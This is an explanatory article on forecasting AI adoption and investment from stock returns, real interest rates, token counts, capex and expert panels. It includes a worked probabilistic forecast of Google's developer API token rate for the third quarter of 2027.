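1. **Build an index of AI use.** For each week, they calculated the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in active users, and put the three on a common scale. They then combined them with a statistical method that finds the weighted sum capturing most of the shared movement. The weights are 0.665 for tokens, 0.559 for dollars and 0.496 for users. The index captures 56.5% of the variation in the three series.
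2. **Measure each stock's exposure.** Over the previous 13 weeks, they estimated how much a stock's return rose when the index rose, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. A stock with an exposure of 0.02 tends to gain an extra 2% in a week when the index is one unit higher.
3. **Sort the stocks.** Each week they ranked all US stocks by exposure and divided them into five groups of about 680.
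4. **Compare later returns.** They recorded how each group did in the following week, giving larger companies more weight, then sorted the stocks again.

Over 108 weeks, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by an average of 0.604 percentage points a week. (Michigan Public gives 0.64, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.) Compounded for a year, that would be about 37% before trading costs. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 points. With every company weighted equally, the gap fell to 0.29 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

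The boom in chip stocks and excitement over new models do not seem to explain the whole gap. It was still 0.35 points after allowing for the returns of semiconductor companies, though with weaker statistical support. Exposed stocks beat the others by 1.7% in the five days around a major model release, but the gap was still 0.34 points when release weeks were left out. The gap was larger for exposure to growth in the use of closed models (0.52 points) than of open-weight models (0.23 points, not statistically significant).

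The result passes part of the test for a leading indicator, because the researchers measured exposure before the returns it predicted. But it predicted share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect, so the study shows which companies investors came to favor as AI use grew. It doesn't measure how much AI the companies use, or whether AI raised their output or profits. The five most exposed companies in the S&P 500 include the used-car seller Carvana and the gas producer Expand Energy. Investors may expect data centers to need a lot of gas, but the study can't establish whether that explains Expand Energy's exposure.

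Borri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Investors may require extra return for the risk of holding exposed stocks, or they may have kept raising their estimates of how much those companies would gain. In the second case, the gap would disappear once expectations stopped changing, and it would reverse if the profits didn't arrive. The sample covers two years of an AI boom but no downturn, and OpenRouter's users are mostly developers.

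### What interest rates might reveal

Stock prices show which companies investors expect to succeed. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates can show whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy, and they developed the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many investors held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. In a standard economic model,

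real rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, θ of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, it would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 13%. Long-term real rates were nowhere near such levels in 2023, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years.

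Low bond yields are much stronger evidence against a confident expectation of explosive growth than against a modest one. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will explode well before a 30-year bond matures. In the model, the bond's payment would then be worth almost nothing because everyone would be so rich, and this possibility lowers the bond's value today by about 10%. Spread over 30 years, that raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points (−ln 0.9 ÷ 30). A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide a 0.35-point increase, but probably not a 2.3-point one.

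Critics also doubt that traders would correct a market that had underestimated AI. Betting on higher interest rates can lose money for years, and the profit is worth little if it arrives when money no longer matters or nobody is alive to spend it. Chow and colleagues answer that a trader needn't wait for transformative AI, because the bet pays as soon as other investors start to expect it. That answer is good only if investors do so well in advance, rather than in the final months.

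Another objection is that workers may not share in the gains from AI. If they expect to lose wages to it, they may save more, which would push interest rates down even as expected economic growth rose. Rates could also rise whether or not AI transforms the economy, because companies that borrow trillions of dollars for data centers compete with other borrowers for the same savings.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors expected less growth or came to see extreme outcomes, including extinction, as less likely. Lower growth expectations would be an odd response to better AI. The releases may have fallen short of what investors had hoped or feared, or the model may leave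 out something important, such as workers saving in case they lose their jobs.

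## How to build a forecast from usage, investment and adoption data

Stock prices and interest rates reflect what investors expect of AI in general, so they can't answer a narrow question such as how many tokens Google's customers will use next year. Usage and investment data can help with that, if a forecaster works through five steps:

1. Define a question that a named source will settle by a known date.
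2. Choose the indicator closest to that question on the chain from investment to value.
3. Set a base rate by extending the indicator's past growth.
4. Check the result against supply limits, such as the number of chips available.
5. Write down in advance what would change the forecast.

### Choosing a question and an indicator

A usable forecasting question specifies the source of its answer and a fallback if that source doesn't provide one. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, is taken from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that surveys AI experts every month. The answer will be the percentage of US work hours assisted by generative AI, as reported in a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study. If that study doesn't provide the figure, an expert panel can substitute a similar one. This is a sensible precaution,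 since the Census Bureau has changed its own AI question twice in three years.

The source's measurements also have to be fine enough. In late 2025 LEAP asked what score the best AI model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment on the results, this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. The experts were too cautious, but a few lucky answers can also decide the outcome when a test has so few problems.

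The table lists what each common indicator can be used to forecast. The horizons are rough judgments based on recent delays and growth rates.

| Indicator | What it can forecast | Horizon | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits for data centers | Computing capacity | 1–2 years | Sites open late or only partly filled |
| Cloud backlog and purchase commitments | Cloud revenue, capex | 1–5 years | Customers can't pay |
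| Capex guidance | Spending in the same year | Up to 1 year | Higher prices or leases look like more chips |
| Chip sales | Running capacity | 1–2 quarters | Wrong assumptions about chip prices |
| Token counts | Later token counts, load on chips | 1–4 quarters | Tokens per task change |
| Revenue run rate | Next quarter's revenue | 1–2 quarters | One unusual month |
| Short-term computing prices | Shortage or surplus | A few months | One large buyer moves the price |
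| Adoption surveys | The same survey later | 1–2 years | New wording, or nearly everyone has adopted |
| Best models' test scores | What cheap models will be able to do | 6–12 months | Tests differ from real work |

An indicator further along the chain can mislead even when it comes from the right company. Google's cloud backlog rose from $155 billion, according to Google (2025), to more than $460 billion two quarters later, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The backlog includes contracts with Anthropic and others that rent Google's chips to run their own models. Those contracts don't add to Google's developer token count, so the increase is not a reliable sign that developers were about to use far more of Google's models.

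### Google's developer token rate in late 2027

The question to forecast is how many tokens a minute Alphabet will report for its first-party model APIs in its results for the third quarter of 2027, which should come out around the end of October. "Nearly 32 billion" would count as 32 billion and "over 100 billion" as 100 billion. If Alphabet publishes no figure, the question is void. This rule matters because a company is more likely to stop publishing when growth disappoints.

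Forecasters also need to check whether the wording of the series changes, because a later description could cover more traffic. In 2025 Google described tokens processed "via direct API use by our customers", while Rijo quotes the latest figure as tokens processed by "first-party model APIs". These two descriptions probably cover the same traffic.

The closest indicator for the base rate is the series itself, which stood at nearly 32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The first two rows below extend its growth, and the other two use a rate from elsewhere.

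| Assumption | Growth in a year | Tokens a minute in Q3 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The past year's growth repeats | 4.6× | 147 billion |
| The latest quarterly rate, 40%, repeats four times | 3.8× | 123 billion |
| Use grows as fast as Epoch AI's estimate of inference capacity | 3.4× | 109 billion |
| Use grows at Goldman Sachs's average rate for the world | 2.2× | 70 billion |

The last rate comes from *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026), in which Goldman Sachs forecasts that worldwide token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, an average of about 2.2-fold a year. But the bank expects the fastest growth first. Its forecast of 47 quadrillion tokens a month in 2028 implies growth of about 2.9-fold a year until then, if the figure is for mid-2028. At that pace, Google would reach 93 billion, so 70 billion is better treated as a low case than as Goldman's implied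 forecast for Google.

Google said in July 2026 that it was short of capacity. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs expected chips to be scarce for another 12 to 18 months, which would end the shortage between May and November 2027. It is therefore unclear whether the shortage will still limit Google in the quarter being forecast.

Capacity limits are less rigid than they appear, however. The 3.4-fold rate from Epoch AI assumes a fixed model, and Google can serve more tokens by moving customers to smaller ones. Software can also raise output. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them at once, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 on the same chips. Most providers probably use this method already, but the next such improvement could also raise output without new hardware. Google could also give developers chips that now serve its own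 products, since developers accounted for only about a quarter of its tokens in May.

The result also depends on which capacity measure is used. Google would reach 147 billion at the 4.6-fold rate that Epoch AI gives for running agents, but only 83 billion at the 2.6-fold rate for raw computing. Supply is therefore a reason to forecast somewhat below the trend, but it doesn't set a firm ceiling.

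The middle of the forecast range should be based on a geometric mean of the estimates, because growth compounds. The first two rows of the table come from the same data and should count as one estimate of about 134 billion. The geometric mean of that estimate and the other two, 109 billion and 70 billion, is 101 billion. Using Goldman's faster near-term pace raises it to 111 billion. A median forecast of 110 billion is close to the higher figure because past forecasts of token use have mostly been too low.

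**The width of the range.** The series is too short to test yearly forecasts, but it allows a small test of quarterly ones. Assuming that each quarter's growth rate would repeat in the next gives forecasts of 14.3 billion, 25.6 billion and 30.3 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. Google reported about 16, 22 and 32 billion. The typical error was about 0.11 on a natural logarithmic scale, or roughly 11%.

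Over four quarters, errors of that size would add up to about 0.22 if they were unrelated (0.11 × √4), because some would cancel out. If they were all in the same direction, they would add up to 0.44. A chip shortage or a price war can push errors in the same direction for several quarters, so 0.4 is a reasonable choice.

If the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve with that spread, the chance of exceeding any level *x* is

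1 − Φ(ln(*x* ÷ 110) ÷ 0.4)

where *x* is in billions and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 150 billion, the value in the outer brackets is 0.78, and the chance is 22%. The central 80% of the curve runs from 66 billion to 184 billion.

| Tokens a minute | From the curve | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 billion | 2% | 5% |
| 50–70 billion | 11% | 11% |
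| 70–100 billion | 28% | 27% |
| 100–150 billion | 37% | 34% |
| 150–200 billion | 15% | 14% |
| Over 200 billion | 7% | 9% |

The adjustment is a matter of judgment, because three quarterly errors are very little evidence about extreme outcomes. The unadjusted curve implies only about one chance in a thousand that Google ends the year below where it started. That is too low, since a price war, a new tokenizer or the loss of a few huge customers could cause a drop. The adjusted 80% range is about 60 billion to 195 billion. The range is wide, but it still excludes many outcomes, including a repeat of the 49-fold growth that Google's company-wide total once had.

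**What would change the forecast.** Reaching 110 billion takes growth of about 36% a quarter, which would put the count near 44 billion in the results for the fourth quarter of 2026. The forecaster can decide now how to respond to a surprise:

- **Below 38 billion.** If growth then returned to 36% a quarter, a count of 38 billion would lead to 96 billion. If the new, slower pace continued, it would lead to 64 billion. The median should fall to about 80 billion, between the two.
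- **Above 50 billion.** By the same reasoning, the median should rise to about 155 billion.
- **A new tokenizer.** Multiply the forecast by the change in tokens for the same text, and leave the view of demand alone.
- **Growth slows and Google stops reporting a shortage.** Demand has probably become the limit, so the capacity-based estimate no longer deserves equal weight.

Writing these rules down early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome number. The next Google count will complete the two quarters of data that Matsuoka wanted before judging whether demand had slowed. He also recommends tracking demand in dollars as well as tokens, after allowing for efficiency gains.

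### Updating after a capex cut

Some news bears on a forecast only indirectly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that demand for AI is slowing, and then a large cloud company cuts its capex guidance. If demand is slowing, the chance of such a cut is 50%. If it isn't, the chance is 15%, because companies also cut guidance when a supplier is late.

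Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. Demand is slowing in 300 of them, and 150 of those bring a cut. Demand is healthy in the other 700, and 105 of those bring a cut. So of the 255 situations with a cut, demand is slowing in 150, or 59%. This calculation is Bayes' rule:

0.30 × 0.50 ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.59

The result depends on how many times more likely a cut is when demand is slowing than when it isn't, here 0.50 ÷ 0.15, or 3.3. This ratio should reflect everything the forecaster has learned, including the company's reasons for the cut. Microsoft, for example, blamed its October 2026 cut on late deliveries. If a cut with that explanation is equally likely whether or not demand is slowing, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%.

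The forecaster can use the same method to update the Google forecast. Suppose the chance of reaching 100 billion tokens a minute is 70% if demand is healthy and 30% if it is slowing. Before the cut, the overall chance is 0.70 × 70% + 0.30 × 30%, or 58%. Afterward it is 0.41 × 70% + 0.59 × 30%, or 46%. The probability of healthy demand falls by 29 points, but the token forecast falls by only 12, because the count could miss 100 billion even if demand is healthy and might still reach it if demand is slowing.

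### Why five signals are worth fewer than five

Suppose a second cloud company cuts its guidance. Applying the ratio of 3.3 again would raise the probability of slowing demand from 59% to 83%. That would be right only if the state of demand were the only link between the two cuts. If both companies were waiting for the same late supplier, the second cut was likely whether or not demand was slowing. Suppose that, once the first company has cut, the chance of a second cut is 80% with slowing demand and 60% with healthy demand. The ratio is then only 1.3, and the probability rises to 66%.

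A simple formula shows how quickly related signals lose value. If *n* signals are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent signals. Five signals with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.3 independent ones. At 0.6 they are worth 1.5, and at 0.9 hardly more than one.

Many AI indicators are correlated because they record the same purchase at different points. Microsoft's capex, Nvidia's revenue and the capacity estimates based on that revenue are one example, and an article that cites all three as separate signs of a boom has only one piece of evidence. Nobody has enough history to measure the correlations well, so a practical rule is to group indicators by data source and count each group once. Developers' token use, a survey of workers and the prices paid for short-term computing come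 from different records, so they count separately, though a popular new model would move all three.

Adding weak signals can also make a forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters. The ten best programs together scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, too small a difference to mean much. All 274 programs together scored 12.08 points below. Many of the programs probably run on the same few language models and would then share mistakes that averaging can't remove.

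### How forecasting groups use these figures

LEAP's questions cover several stages of the chain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the LEAP panel has more than 330 AI and economics experts and 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panelists give probabilities and reasons, and the institute reports the median for each group.

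The median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is close to the middle of the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108, which suggests that many panelists started from the agency's projection. The median forecast implies growth of 17% a year, far slower than the growth in AI computing. Both growth rates can be right because these data centers also do other work and newer chips do more calculations per watt.

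Private AI investment worldwide passed the panel's 2030 forecast in 2025. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the panel expected investment to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, but Stanford HAI's figure for 2025 was $344.7 billion. The two figures may use dollars of different years, but US prices rose only about a fifth between 2021 and 2025, too little to explain the gap.

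A forecast about capabilities shows how much the choice of base rate matters. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Extending METR's original, outdated doubling time of seven months from the April baseline also gives 3.4 hours by December, though the panelists may have reached their number another way. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR published in November would have given about 7.5 hours.

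These misses fit a wider pattern. Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster can respond by extending the upper end of a range, as in the Google example. Raising every forecast by a fixed amount would be riskier, because 18 months of fast progress is effectively one observation.

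Some forecasts treat computing as an input to a larger question. In a survey that METR (2025) published with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought a large speed-up in physical computing was unlikely, so most of any acceleration would have to come from better methods, which capex doesn't measure.

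Epoch AI relies more on explicit models, such as its comparison of token supply and demand, than on panels. Because it publishes each assumption, a reader who thinks prompts will get longer can change the assumed length and recalculate. It also tracks large data centers through satellite images and building permits, which it describes as an early signal of how fast capacity is expanding. Permits and foundations appear well before any chip runs, but forecasters can learn little from them about who will use the capacity.

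Goldman's analysts built their forecast from individual tasks. They simulated agents doing jobs such as booking travel or handling calls to a help line, counted the tokens, and combined the counts with estimates of how many people and firms will use agents. They expect only 12% of knowledge workers to be using agents in 2030. This method can account for changes that don't show up in past growth, such as the arrival of agents. But it multiplies several uncertain numbers, so if the number of users and the tokens per task are both twice as high as expected, actual consumption will be four times the forecast.

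Forecasters can also ask AI for a second opinion. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The question about Google's token rate is an ordinary one. It is not yet known whether AI systems are as good at conditional questions, such as how much a capex cut should lower the Google forecast, so forecasters have good reason to do that calculation by hand as well.
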